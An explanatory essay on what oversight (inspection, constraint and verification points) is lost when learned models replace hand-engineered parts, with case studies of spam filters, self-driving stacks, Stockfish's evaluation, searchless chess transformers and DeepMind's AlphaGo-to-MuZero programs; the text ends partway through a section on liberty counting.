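# What oversight is lost when learned models replace hand-engineered parts of AI systems

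## Hand-engineered parts and the oversight they allow

Most AI systems combine hand-engineered and learned components. A *hand-engineered component* is a part whose content people wrote or chose, such as a rule, a list of features to measure, a search procedure or a simulator. A *learned component* gets its content from *training*, in which a program adjusts a large set of numbers until the outputs match given examples or earn a high reward. Developers have been replacing hand-engineered components with learned ones for decades, first in speech recognition and computer vision, and more recently in the chess program Stockfish and Tesla's driving software. The later version, called the *successor system* here, usually performs better. But the hand-engineered component often let people see what the system was doing, forbid some of it, or check it, even though nobody had written this into the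 component's specification.

A toy spam filter shows the difference. Suppose it gives each message the score

score = L + 4P − 10A

where L is the number of links, counted up to five, P is 1 if the text asks for a password and 0 if not, and A is 1 if the sender is in the recipient's address book and 0 if not. The filter blocks anything that scores above 3. A stranger's message with two links and a password request scores 2 + 4 = 6, and anyone can see that the password request did most of the work. If links turn out to be a poor signal, an engineer can set their weight to zero and know exactly what will now get through: messages from strangers with four or five links and no password request. One line of arithmetic also settles a property for every message that anyone could ever send. With A = 1 the score is at most 5 + 4 − 10 = −1, so the filter never blocks a known correspondent.

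A *neural network* can produce a spam score too. It turns the message into a list of numbers, multiplies them by *weights*, adds up the products, and sets any negative sum to zero. It passes the results to another layer, which does the same with different weights, and after many layers the network outputs a single number, the score. To set the weights, a training program repeatedly runs the network on messages that people have already labelled, measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The network will probably catch spam that the formula misses, because it can use wording that no engineer thought to list.

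An engineer can print every intermediate number in a learned model and still understand little about what it is doing. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes neurons in ordinary networks as responding in unpredictable patterns that match no human concept. Single weights are no easier to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports explanations for a large share of the weights in networks trained to keep most weights at zero, but no such result for ordinary dense networks.

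Changing the network is also harder, because it has no weight for links that an engineer could set to zero. The engineer can retrain it without links, but that may change how it treats everything else. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, calls this effect "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Testing mostly means trying examples, though proof is possible in some cases. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) applies formal verification to a network that steers a car from camera images in poor visibility. All of its evidence comes from a simulator, with two roads, one camera and steering as the only learned command.

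### Three kinds of hook, and three questions to ask of them

An *oversight hook* is a place in a system where a person or another program can read, limit or check what the system does. An *inspection point* shows an intermediate quantity, such as L, P or A, in terms a person understands. A *constraint point* lets someone forbid, limit or switch off a behaviour without retraining, for example by changing the formula's weights or threshold. A *verification point* lets someone test a stated property in isolation, or prove it, as with the address-book guarantee.

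Some means of oversight survive when a network replaces the formula, or are easy to restore. For example, a line of code that delivers all mail from senders in the address book, whatever score the network gives, restores the guarantee that their messages get through. A separate check like this, which can block or replace a learned model's output, is called a *guard*. It does not restore the ability to see why a stranger's message scored 6.

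We can judge how useful a hook is by whether it shows or controls what really drives the behaviour (its faithfulness), how much of the behaviour it covers, and whether only the developer has access to it or a user or regulator does too.

The spam formula is faithful almost by construction because its terms are the computation, although P is only as good as the code that detects password requests. Checking whether an explanation of a learned model is faithful takes an experiment. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on Python code, and in the sparsest of these only about one weight in a thousand was not zero. They then isolated the handful of connections, a "circuit", that seemed to carry out a simple task such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. The model still did the task when they froze every neuron outside the circuit at its average value, but performed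 badly when they disabled the circuit alone. This is good evidence that the circuit drives the behaviour. Coverage was limited to 20 hand-made tasks, each a choice between two possible continuations. Access was also narrow, since explaining one circuit took a researcher roughly a day even after a program had done the pruning.

Regulators tend to need distinct components with identifiable ways of failing. *Testing Between the Test Cases* points out that ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, assigns safety requirements to components whose failure modes engineers can list. A single network that turns camera images into steering commands is one component, and engineers have no obvious way to list its failure modes.

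### When the part goes and the interface stays

Developers can replace a hand-written component with a learned one without changing the form of the data it passes on. In a self-driving car, for example, one module may detect objects and another plan a path. The *module interface*, meaning the defined data that one part passes to the next, is then a list of objects with their positions and speeds. If a neural network replaces the hand-written detector, nobody can read how the new detector recognised a pedestrian. But an engineer can still check whether the pedestrian is on the list, test the planner with an invented list that includes a child behind a parked van, and forbid any path that crosses a listed object. Removing the list makes all three impossible, and engineers lose oversight of the planner as well as the detector, so losing an interface usually reduces oversight more than losing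 a hand-written component.

An *end-to-end model* is trained as a whole, from raw input to final output, without requiring human-defined steps in between. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, says that such designs perform better but are less interpretable, which raises concerns about debugging, verification and safety guarantees. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) adds that they lack intermediate checks, without which robustness in critical situations is hard to ensure.

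A system trained as a whole can still have an interface that people can inspect. The robotaxi company Waymo builds its software around what it calls a *world model*, a part that predicts what will happen next. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), error signals flow through all the components during training, and the components exchange embeddings, long lists of numbers to which nobody has assigned a meaning. The model also outputs objects, their attributes and elements of the road layout, which Waymo uses to validate the system's decisions as the car drives. These outputs may not faithfully reflect the basis for a decision, because the part that generates the car's path also receives the embeddings and could rely on something that the list of objects leaves out.

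### Why developers remove these parts

The best-known argument for replacing hand-engineered parts with learned ones comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), by Richard Sutton, who researches reinforcement learning (training by reward). Sutton observes that computation keeps getting cheaper, yet researchers work as if the amount available to them were fixed. If it were, building in human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system. This helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but progress then levels off, and an approach that scales up search and learning overtakes it. Sutton's cases include the chess machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. Go followed the same course two decades later. In speech recognition, statistical models had beaten systems built on knowledge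 of phonemes and the vocal tract as early as the 1970s.

Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" is about performance and does not discuss oversight. It accepts some of what programmers write, since Sutton counts search among the general methods that scale. It objects to building in content, such as knowledge of space, objects, multiple agents, and symmetries. Yet objects and other agents are what an engineer would want to see listed when inspecting a self-driving car.

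The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, replied within about a week that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere in the system. People had designed the front end of the image-recognition networks of the day to treat an object as the same wherever it appears in the frame. They also chose the architecture, the training regime and the labels. Where people had left knowledge out, the networks made mistakes. One of them took a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph limit sign. Brooks argued that no human makes this mistake, because people know that stop signs are red. He wanted everything a solution requires to be counted, including human effort, money and electricity. Though Brooks did not pursue this point, moving ingenuity into a training set also affects oversight, because it then shapes all later behaviour at once and nobody can use it to inspect or block a particular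 decision.

On performance, recent evidence from AI agents supports Sutton. Developers of agents that build machine-learning systems often wrap a language model in a harness, an outer program that runs the model's code and uses fixed rules to decide which attempt to refine next. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared four published harnesses with one plain working session, using the same model, hardware and time for each. The plain session matched or beat the harnesses with every frontier model tested. A harness did better on average only with a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, and even there the confidence intervals for the medal rate overlapped. A developer who drops the harness loses a search rule that people could read and edit, but with frontier models loses no performance on these benchmarks.

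A more everyday reason to replace hand-engineered parts is that they are hard to maintain. Early self-driving software had separate modules for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and noticing that a light had changed. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the result as "modular spaghetti" that nobody can maintain at scale. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, found explicit modules much easier to debug but human values "really difficult" to codify. Both companies are explaining their own choices and give no measurements, but their accounts point to a real limit of hand-written code. A three-term formula is easy to read, but there may be nobody who understands the whole of a system with tens of thousands of interacting rules. Sculley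 and colleagues, at Google, described data-preparation code that grows into "pipeline jungles", and abandoned experimental branches whose interactions become difficult or impossible to test. They cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete code of this kind behaved unexpectedly. Much of the mess they describe grew up around learned models, so replacing one more part with a network does not necessarily remove it. Still, the oversight a successor system allows should be compared with the oversight people actually had before, which was sometimes poor.

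Fixed interfaces also cause errors. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes how driving modules lose information through thresholds and filters. If a detector passes on only objects it rates at least 50% likely, it drops a pedestrian rated at 40%, and the planner cannot slow down for them. Training the modules separately causes further errors, because a detector tuned to find every object equally well does not prioritise the ones that matter for the next manoeuvre.

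Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured how much accuracy can be lost through such an interface. They split the solving of mathematics problems into four stages, each a separate call to the same language model, and varied only whether the later stages still received the original problem. In the worst case, gemma-3-12B solved 15.0% of problems when each stage received only the previous stage's output, and 55.5% when it also received the original problem. A single undivided call reached 79.5%. In a three-stage version, the first stage had to list the numerical quantities. When the instruction also asked for "every relationship stated between them", the loss fell from 36.5 points to 7.0, so a badly chosen interface can account for most of the loss. Sending the original problem to every stage also helps, but it weakens oversight, because later stages no longer work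 from the written message alone and reading it reveals less about the answer.

### The capability penalty

The *capability penalty* of a hook is the performance lost, at equal compute (the amount of calculation) and data, because developers keep or add that hook. Successor systems tend to use more compute and data than the systems they replace, so some of the improvement in a before-and-after comparison can come from those increases rather than from removing the hook. The comparison also depends on how compute is measured. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) counted arithmetic operations and found that two models with the same count could differ as much as tenfold in training time.

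A hook can require more resources in training or in running the finished system, or it can reduce performance, and developers can often trade one of these penalties for another. The alignment researcher Jan Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, proposes measuring lost performance by the extra running compute needed to recover it. If a safer model has to produce two answers and keep the better one to match its rival, its tax is 100%. The readable models of Gao and colleagues need 100 to 1,000 times more compute, in both training and running, than ordinary models of comparable capability. With the same amount of compute as ordinary models, they would be much weaker. Leike argues that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, but that a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research.

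Researchers usually measure penalties on small models, and the figure may not hold for large ones. A model's error often falls with training compute C roughly as F × C^(−γ), where F sets the starting level and γ the rate of improvement. For a design with a hook (h) and one without (0), the ratio of the two errors is

(F_h / F_0) × C^(γ_0 − γ_h)

The ratio stays the same at every size only if the rates are exactly equal. Suppose the design with the hook starts with 20% less error, but its γ is lower by 0.05. After a thousandfold increase in compute, the ratio is 0.8 × 1.41, or about 1.13, so the design with the hook now has about 13% more error.

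Measurements of how hand-built structure affects performance vary. Brehmer and colleagues built a physical symmetry into a network that predicts how rigid objects move and collide, so that when the scene is rotated, the prediction rotates with it. This property holds for every input by design, so it serves as a kind of verification point. The network beat an ordinary one by a similar factor at every compute budget over a thousandfold range. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that when networks predicted the forces between atoms, the advantage of built-in symmetry grew with compute, at least for models that fit on a single graphics processor. This contradicts the usual reading of Sutton. Symmetry is a favourable case, however, because the laws of physics obey it exactly, while few rules about spam or traffic are that reliable.

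The performance penalty from safety training can shrink as models grow. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found that small models did worse on a wide range of tests after training on people's preferences, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better on tests given without worked examples. Reassuring curves from small models can also mislead. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) proved that when a penalty is a sum of parts that each grow as a different power of model size, a fit on small models underestimates the growth at large sizes. In 100√N + N, for example, the slower-growing term is 1,000 and the faster-growing term is 100 when N = 100. When N = 1,000,000, they are 100,000 and 1,000,000.

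The trend for readable networks is mixed. Gao and colleagues found a better trade-off between capability and readability as they made their sparse models larger, but struggled to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still listed that limit as a challenge.

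## Chess engines: losing the itemised evaluation

A chess engine has two main parts. The *search* tries out sequences of moves, and the *evaluation* scores the positions the search reaches. Volunteers develop Stockfish, a free engine that regularly wins the computer championships. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives Stockfish's rating in April 2026 as 3652 Elo, against 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, an engine built around a neural network. On the Elo scale, a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%.

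Until 2020, Stockfish's search and evaluation were both readable code written by people. The developers have since replaced the evaluation with a neural network and kept the search.

### A score that people could take apart

The old evaluation, which developers call "classical", was a sum of named terms. A University of Vermont course page prints the code for the middlegame. It starts at zero and adds White's advantage over Black in piece values, pawn structure, mobility, threats, space, king safety and a few other things. Stockfish worked out one total with middlegame weights and another with endgame weights, because an exposed king, for example, matters more while the queens are still on the board. It then blended the two:

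score = w × M + (1 − w) × E

M is the middlegame total and E is the endgame total. The weight w falls from 1 to 0 as pieces other than pawns leave the board.

Typing `eval` printed every term of the evaluation. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957* (2021) preserves an example in which the two sides have the same pieces but White is a pawn down. Positive numbers favour White, and one unit is worth roughly one pawn.

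| Term | Middlegame | Endgame |
|---|---|---|
| Material | −0.73 | −1.55 |
| Imbalance (combinations of pieces) | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| Pawn structure | +0.16 | +0.25 |
| Knights, bishops, rooks and queens (four rows in the original) | +0.06 | −0.26 |
| Mobility | +0.83 | +1.10 |
| King safety | −0.27 | −0.07 |
| Threats | −0.46 | −0.59 |
| Passed pawns | −0.79 | −0.82 |
| Space | +0.37 | 0.00 |
| Winnable (chances of converting an advantage) | 0.00 | −0.03 |
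| Total, as printed | −1.03 | −2.14 |

A club player can see from this that White's pieces have more freedom, but Black has an extra pawn and two passed pawns, which no enemy pawn can stop. Each side has lost only one knight, so w is about 0.98 and the blend is 0.98 × (−1.03) + 0.02 × (−2.14), or about −1.05. Stockfish rounded in coarse steps and printed −1.00. A developer who switched off the passed-pawn term would raise the middlegame total by 0.79, to −0.24. Developers could also test whether changing one term made the engine stronger by having volunteers' computers play thousands of games.

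By the time of this example, Stockfish already had a neural network, which scored the same position at +1.54, and the engine's final score was +2.38. The table therefore fully explained a score that the engine did not use and that had the opposite sign to the final score. The table had lost most of its faithfulness to the engine's actual evaluation two years before developers deleted the code.

### The network that replaced it

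The network is an NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network", a design that came from programs for shogi (Japanese chess). At first, its inputs were little more than which piece stands on which square. A move changes only a few of these inputs, so the engine can update part of the calculation instead of repeating all of it. An ordinary processor can therefore run the network fast enough to search millions of positions.

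The Stockfish project added the network on 6 August 2020, having trained it on the engine's own evaluations of millions of positions, each from a search of moderate depth. The early networks therefore learned from the hand-written evaluation they later replaced. The network gained about 93 Elo in a test of 60,000 games and about 89 Elo in another of 40,000. Users had to turn it on at first, but Stockfish 12 made it the default and kept the classical evaluation alongside it. Its advantage later grew to about 250 Elo, which corresponds to an expected score of about 81%.

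Stockfish's developers removed the classical evaluation in July 2023. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* reproduces their reasons. They had kept the old code frozen, hoping it would supply ideas for the network or the search, but after five releases it had not. It made up roughly 25% of Stockfish and was still used only to score positions nearly decided by a large difference in material, where its speed mattered more than its mistakes. In three tests of 100,000 games each, removing it lost 2.35, 1.74 and 1.70 Elo, with margins of error of about one point. The first official release without it was Stockfish 16.1, in 2024, which also dropped the "Use NNUE" option for switching the network off.

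The classical evaluation's effect on the engine's strength depended on how it was used. The engine was about 250 Elo weaker when the classical evaluation chose the moves. Keeping it in a minor role added about two Elo, but developers had to maintain a quarter of the codebase for it, and in that role it rarely explained the engine's moves.

### What the printout still shows, and what changed in 2026

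The network's part of the printout remained after the classical table was removed. The `eval` command takes each piece off the board in turn, runs the network again and reports the difference as that piece's value. In the 2021 example, the white rook on g2 was worth 6.03 and the one on b1 only 4.81. A player can see that the g2 rook matters more, but not why. The command also splits the network's score into a material part and a positional part, which were +0.57 and −2.12 from Black's point of view. The classical table divided its positional score among about ten named terms, but the command doesn't break down the −2.12 any further.

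Stockfish 15.1 also changed the unit of the score, so that +1 now means a certain likelihood of winning instead of one pawn. This is arguably easier to understand, but nobody can check it by counting pieces.

In 2026 the developers put some human chess knowledge back. Stockfish 18, released in January, added "threat inputs", which encode which pieces are under attack. According to the commit text in *Stockfish TI is coming*, a forum thread, each input describes a pair of pieces and their squares. The release gained up to 46 Elo over version 17. Stockfish 19 removed redundant threat inputs, added inputs for pairs of pawns, and gained up to 44 more. Both releases also changed other things, so the inputs cannot explain all of the gains. Still, the gains fit Brooks's point that human ingenuity moves to another part of the system. The new inputs do little for oversight, because an engineer knows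 that the network receives the fact that a rook attacks a knight but cannot look up how much that fact counts, as the "Threats" row once allowed.

The developers also removed the second, smaller network that version 16.1 had introduced for lopsided positions, which had been the classical evaluation's last job. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260504-0632* (2026) records its removal on 4 May, mainly to avoid maintaining and training two designs. The change failed both of the project's tests for lost strength, and the game counts imply a loss of about 3 Elo in fast games and 0.5 in very slow ones. In one game, the small network seemed to misjudge a fortress, a position in which the side with more material cannot break through. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0944* (2026) records that six days later a developer deleted `simple_eval`, a short hand-written function that only counted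 material, because it was no longer needed.

### Should the old evaluation have stayed as a teaching aid?

The 2023 removal started an argument among chess programmers. In the TalkChess forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, Soszynski (2023) asked what unticking "Use NNUE" now did and learned that the option was gone. The ShashChess developer amchess (2023), whose engine is derived from Stockfish, called the removal a very bad idea. The old terms corresponded to ideas in strategy books, so a student could compare the old evaluation with the network's and see where human understanding stopped. A program could also switch terms off to imitate a weaker human, whereas Stockfish's own handicap mode just made random mistakes. In amchess's view, keeping the old evaluation as an option would not have reduced playing strength.

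syzygy (2023), another programmer in the thread, answered that the classical evaluation was a lot of code, that standard Stockfish had never let users change its weights, and that anyone who wanted the old evaluation could run an old version. Someone who wanted to adjust the terms needed a modified engine in any case, and ShashChess was one. It did in fact keep the old code for its handicap mode.

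The better case on changing the evaluation was syzygy's, since ordinary users never had that constraint point. They did have an inspection point, because the standard program printed the table, and a switch that let them play against the classical evaluation alone. New versions offer neither, but old versions still have both and are fairly strong. One poster in the thread reported that Stockfish 16 without its network still ranked among the top 15 engines.

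The teaching argument is weaker than it looks. In the 2021 example, the two evaluations were −1.00 and +1.54. The table would itemise only the −1.00, but a student would want to understand the +1.54. amchess reported that many grandmasters found the comparison useful, which may well be true, but offered no test of it. Nor did anyone show that an engine with some terms switched off plays like a weaker human. Althoff asked whether a network trained on games of the desired strength would work instead. The Maia project had already trained networks on 12 million human games to predict moves at different levels of play.

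In *About removal of classical evaluation*, a discussion on the project's pages, one user raised a separate, procedural objection that the change would have failed the test Stockfish applies to ordinary simplifications. All three measured losses were larger than their margins of error, which supports the objection. Another participant replied that the second, smaller network already did the same job and gained more Elo. The maintainers had accepted a small loss to simplify the code, as they would again in 2026.

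### The search stayed readable

Stockfish still uses a hand-written search. It follows moves and replies to a certain depth, scores the positions at the end, and works backwards, assuming each side picks its best option. It uses *alpha-beta pruning* to skip lines that cannot change the result. The engine then prints the line of play it expects, and the score it reports is the evaluation of the position at the end of that line.

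One poster in Soszynski's thread compared two builds with the same search in a position where White was under pressure. The build with the old mixed evaluation selected a queen capture and scored the position at −2.85. The build with only the network moved a rook to f4 and scored it at 0.00. In its printed line, White brings the queen over to attack the king and draws by giving check repeatedly. A reader can follow this without understanding the network, and a player who doubts one of Black's replies can enter another and see what the engine does. The poster chose the position, so the comparison is not evidence about which build is stronger, but it shows that a reader can still check the moves that explain a score. The reader does have to take the evaluation of the final position on trust.

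### Playing without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind removed the search as well in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, which gave about 15 billion estimates. They then trained a *transformer*, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict these estimates. Their program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without examining any replies.

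The largest version of the transformer, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs there. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap: humans resign lost games that programs play on, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. In their own tournament, the transformer also scored 2299, while the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data scored 2711. Leela scored 2858 with a small search and 2418 without search, using the better of its two networks, so search added about 440 points.

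A user of the searchless program can still see an estimated chance of winning for every move, but has no expected line of play to check. The program also had two faults in areas that search code normally handles.

A chess game is a draw if the same position occurs three times. The transformer's input describes only the current position, so the network cannot detect a repetition. Ruoss and colleagues added a rule that checks whether a move would complete the third repetition and, if so, sets its winning chance to 50%. This detects the draw one move ahead, but the program still cannot steer away from it earlier. Stockfish tracks repetitions in written code, and when the developers of version 18 found a rare error in that code, involving pinned pieces and en passant captures, they could fix it directly.

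The other fault appeared in won games. The training data gave every forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning, so a mate in three and a mate in five were rated equally. The program also keeps no record of its previous plan, so it could drift from one winning plan to another until it drew or even lost. To prevent this, the program checks whether its top five moves all have predicted winning chances above 99%. If Stockfish confirms this, the program plays whichever of the five moves Stockfish rates highest. Stockfish is a search engine, so the player described as searchless relied on search to finish its won games. Both remedies are guards that work because chess has exact rules and a stronger program was available to consult.

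Stronger networks soon followed. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledged that those in Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team's *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) outperformed theirs at a comparable size and with less computation, because of design choices specific to chess.

### Look-ahead inside the network

A network may have learned to look ahead even if it runs without a search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, using Leela's policy network, which gives a probability to each legal move. This network normally guides a hand-written search, but they studied it alone, on 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker network did not.

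The researchers first ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered copy with a different best move. They then copied the internal numbers for one square from the altered run into the original run. If the network then gave the correct move a much lower probability, the replaced numbers had contained information it needed. The square where the player's next move would land, after the opponent's reply, was unusually important. In one middle layer, swapping its numbers had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. The researchers also trained a *probe*, a small program that predicts a fact from a network's internal numbers. It identified the player's next move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

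Jenner and colleagues did not work out the network's procedure, and they studied only a single line of play in hard puzzles. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of moves up to seven half-moves ahead, though the traces of the furthest moves were faint. The network also seemed to compare alternative lines, since disrupting one often switched its output to another. The results varied considerably between types of position, so a method that recovers the planned moves in one kind of puzzle may fail in another.

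The network does not always play the move that its look-ahead supports. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same Leela network would choose if it stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move and the final output did not. The winning line ended in checkmate in nearly half of them. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had described also worked in these puzzles, but later layers overrode it, usually in favour of a quieter move.

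Sandmann and colleagues used the hand-written terms of Stockfish 8 to measure what the later layers preferred, as earlier researchers had done with AlphaZero. The later layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and less to attacking the opponent's. When the researchers shifted the network's internal numbers away from this caution, it solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 it had previously failed and fail 129 it had previously solved. Neither side in the 2023 dispute had mentioned that the classical evaluation could be used this way, which required only an old release of Stockfish.

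Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, came closer to an itemised account. They approximated a newer Leela network with a large set of *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Three chess players rated how consistently each feature responded to the same kind of thing, on a scale from 1 to 5. The two types of feature averaged 4.15 and 3.73, while the network's own neurons averaged 2.05. In one position White could give checkmate at once, but the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8% and gave a pawn capture 35.8%. Lin and colleagues traced the checkmate's low probability to features that put too much weight on defence.

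These features are less reliable than the old terms. The classical "king safety" term was the same calculation in every position. The feature for an enemy knight matched its description every time, but one labelled as a checkmate threat by the enemy queen matched its label in 67% of the cases where it was active, and it was active in only 10% of the positions with such a threat.

Reading a plan inside the network is therefore a poor substitute for reading the line that a search prints. The printed line starts with the move the engine has chosen. But in Sandmann and colleagues' puzzles, a correct reading of the network's look-ahead would have pointed to a move the network did not play. When the researchers turned Leela's hand-written search back on and gave it enough time, the engine found the right moves again.

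## From AlphaGo to MuZero: removing features, then rules

Every chess program described above relied on written code for the rules of chess, at least to list the legal moves. DeepMind removed human help in stages from the programs it built for Go between 2015 and 2019. AlphaGo learned from human games and used hand-written code to work out facts about each position. AlphaGo Zero used neither. AlphaZero dropped an assumption that holds for Go but not for chess, and MuZero removed the rules of the game from the search.

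In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

All four programs choose moves with *Monte Carlo tree search*, a written procedure that runs many simulations from the current position. At each step of a simulation, the program follows the move with the highest value of

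Q + c × P / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of earlier simulations that used the move, P is the probability a network assigns to the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The factor c grows slowly with the total number of tries. When the program reaches a new position, it evaluates that position and adds the result to the averages of the moves that led there. When the search ends, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

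### What people supplied to AlphaGo

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained a policy network on about 30 million positions from human games on the KGS server. The network predicted the human's move 57% of the time. They improved a copy of the network by playing it against earlier versions of itself, then used the improved copy's games to train a *value network*, which estimates who will win.

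The policy network received each position as 48 grids of numbers, only three of which showed the stones themselves. Hand-written code calculated how many liberties each group had, how many stones a move would capture, how many liberties would remain afterwards, and whether a *ladder* would succeed. In a ladder, one player chases a group across the board, leaving it a single liberty after each move, and a stone on the far side can decide the outcome. Another grid marked the moves that were legal and did not fill the player's own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group alive.

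AlphaGo also used *playouts*. A fast but much weaker policy, built on small patterns of stones, played both sides from the position being evaluated to the end of the game, and hand-written code counted the score. AlphaGo then averaged the result with the value network's estimate. A person could replay any playout and confirm who had won. The playouts were therefore an accurate record of half of the evaluation, but they only showed how the game might go between two weak players.

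AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. The playouts seemed essential at that stage, since the single-machine version was rated 2890 with them and 2177 without them.

The hand-made inputs mattered less. Silver and colleagues trained policy networks of the same size on fewer grids and had each play, with AlphaGo's search, against the full version. The network that received only the stones and how recently each had been played won 34% of its games. Adding the liberty counts raised this to 40%. Together, the hand-made inputs were therefore worth about 115 Elo points, perhaps 45 of them from the liberty counts. The measurement is fairly clean, but it applies to a small network that learned from human moves.

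### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

The next program, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and learned only from games against itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it just 17 grids as input, showing the stones in the last eight positions and whose turn it was. They removed the playouts and let the program fill its own eyes, a type of move that all earlier programs had ruled out. They kept the exact rules, which the search used to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves and score finished games.

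After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network that trained for 40 days reached a rating of 5185, compared with 3739 for the Lee Sedol version. The researchers had also redesigned the network, so the gap of 1,446 points cannot all be credited to removing human knowledge. In separate tests on a fixed set of games, switching to a newer type of network, called a residual network, added over 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added around 600 more. Neither change removed any human knowledge. The tests used different conditions from the final tournament, so these gains cannot simply be subtracted from the gap, but they could explain most of it.

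A program called AlphaGo Master allows a closer comparison. It had the same kind of network, search and self-play training as AlphaGo Zero, but it kept the hand-made inputs and playouts and began by learning from human games. Its rating was 4858, 327 points below AlphaGo Zero's, and it lost a match to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. Because AlphaGo Zero dropped the hand-made inputs, the playouts and the human games together, the effect of dropping the inputs alone cannot be determined from this gap.

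Silver and colleagues tested the effect of human games separately by training a network of AlphaGo Zero's design to predict human moves. It predicted them better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught network was the stronger player within 24 hours of training. Learning without human games also changed the order in which skills appeared. Human beginners learn ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only much later in its training. AlphaGo had received the answer to every ladder from hand-written code.

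AlphaZero applied the same method to chess, shogi and Go, which meant giving up an assumption about symmetry. Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change how good the position is for Black, but it can in chess, because pawns move in only one direction. AlphaGo Zero trained on all eight orientations of each position and picked one at random for each evaluation, while AlphaZero did neither. Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, report that it nevertheless won 61% of its games against a version of AlphaGo Zero with the same number of training steps. In 1,000 games of chess against the 2016 champion version of Stockfish, which still had its hand-written evaluation, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6.

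Symmetry can serve as a verification point in Go too. If a program evaluates all eight orientations of the board and averages the results, rotating the board cannot change its answer. In the original AlphaGo experiments, this averaging raised a policy network's success from 67% to 69% when it played without search. In timed games with search, its win rate fell from 55% to 5%, presumably because each evaluation took about eight times as long. AlphaGo Zero instead chose an orientation at random, which took far less computation but evened out differences only on average.

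| Program | Human games | Hand-made inputs and playouts | Exact rules in the search | Strength in Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (Lee Sedol version) | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | No | Yes | 5185 |
| AlphaZero | No | No | Yes | Won 61% against AlphaGo Zero |
| MuZero | No | No | No | Slightly above AlphaZero |

AlphaZero still contained a good deal of hand-written knowledge about each game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists the exact rules, inputs for castling rights and repeated positions, and a move encoding based on how the pieces move. Both the inputs and the simulator therefore accounted for repetitions, which the searchless chess transformer could not detect.

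### What a liberty count guarantees

The code for counting liberties is short. It starts with one stone, adds every touching stone of the same colour, and repeats this until there are no more to add. It then lists the empty points next to the group, deletes duplicates and counts the rest.

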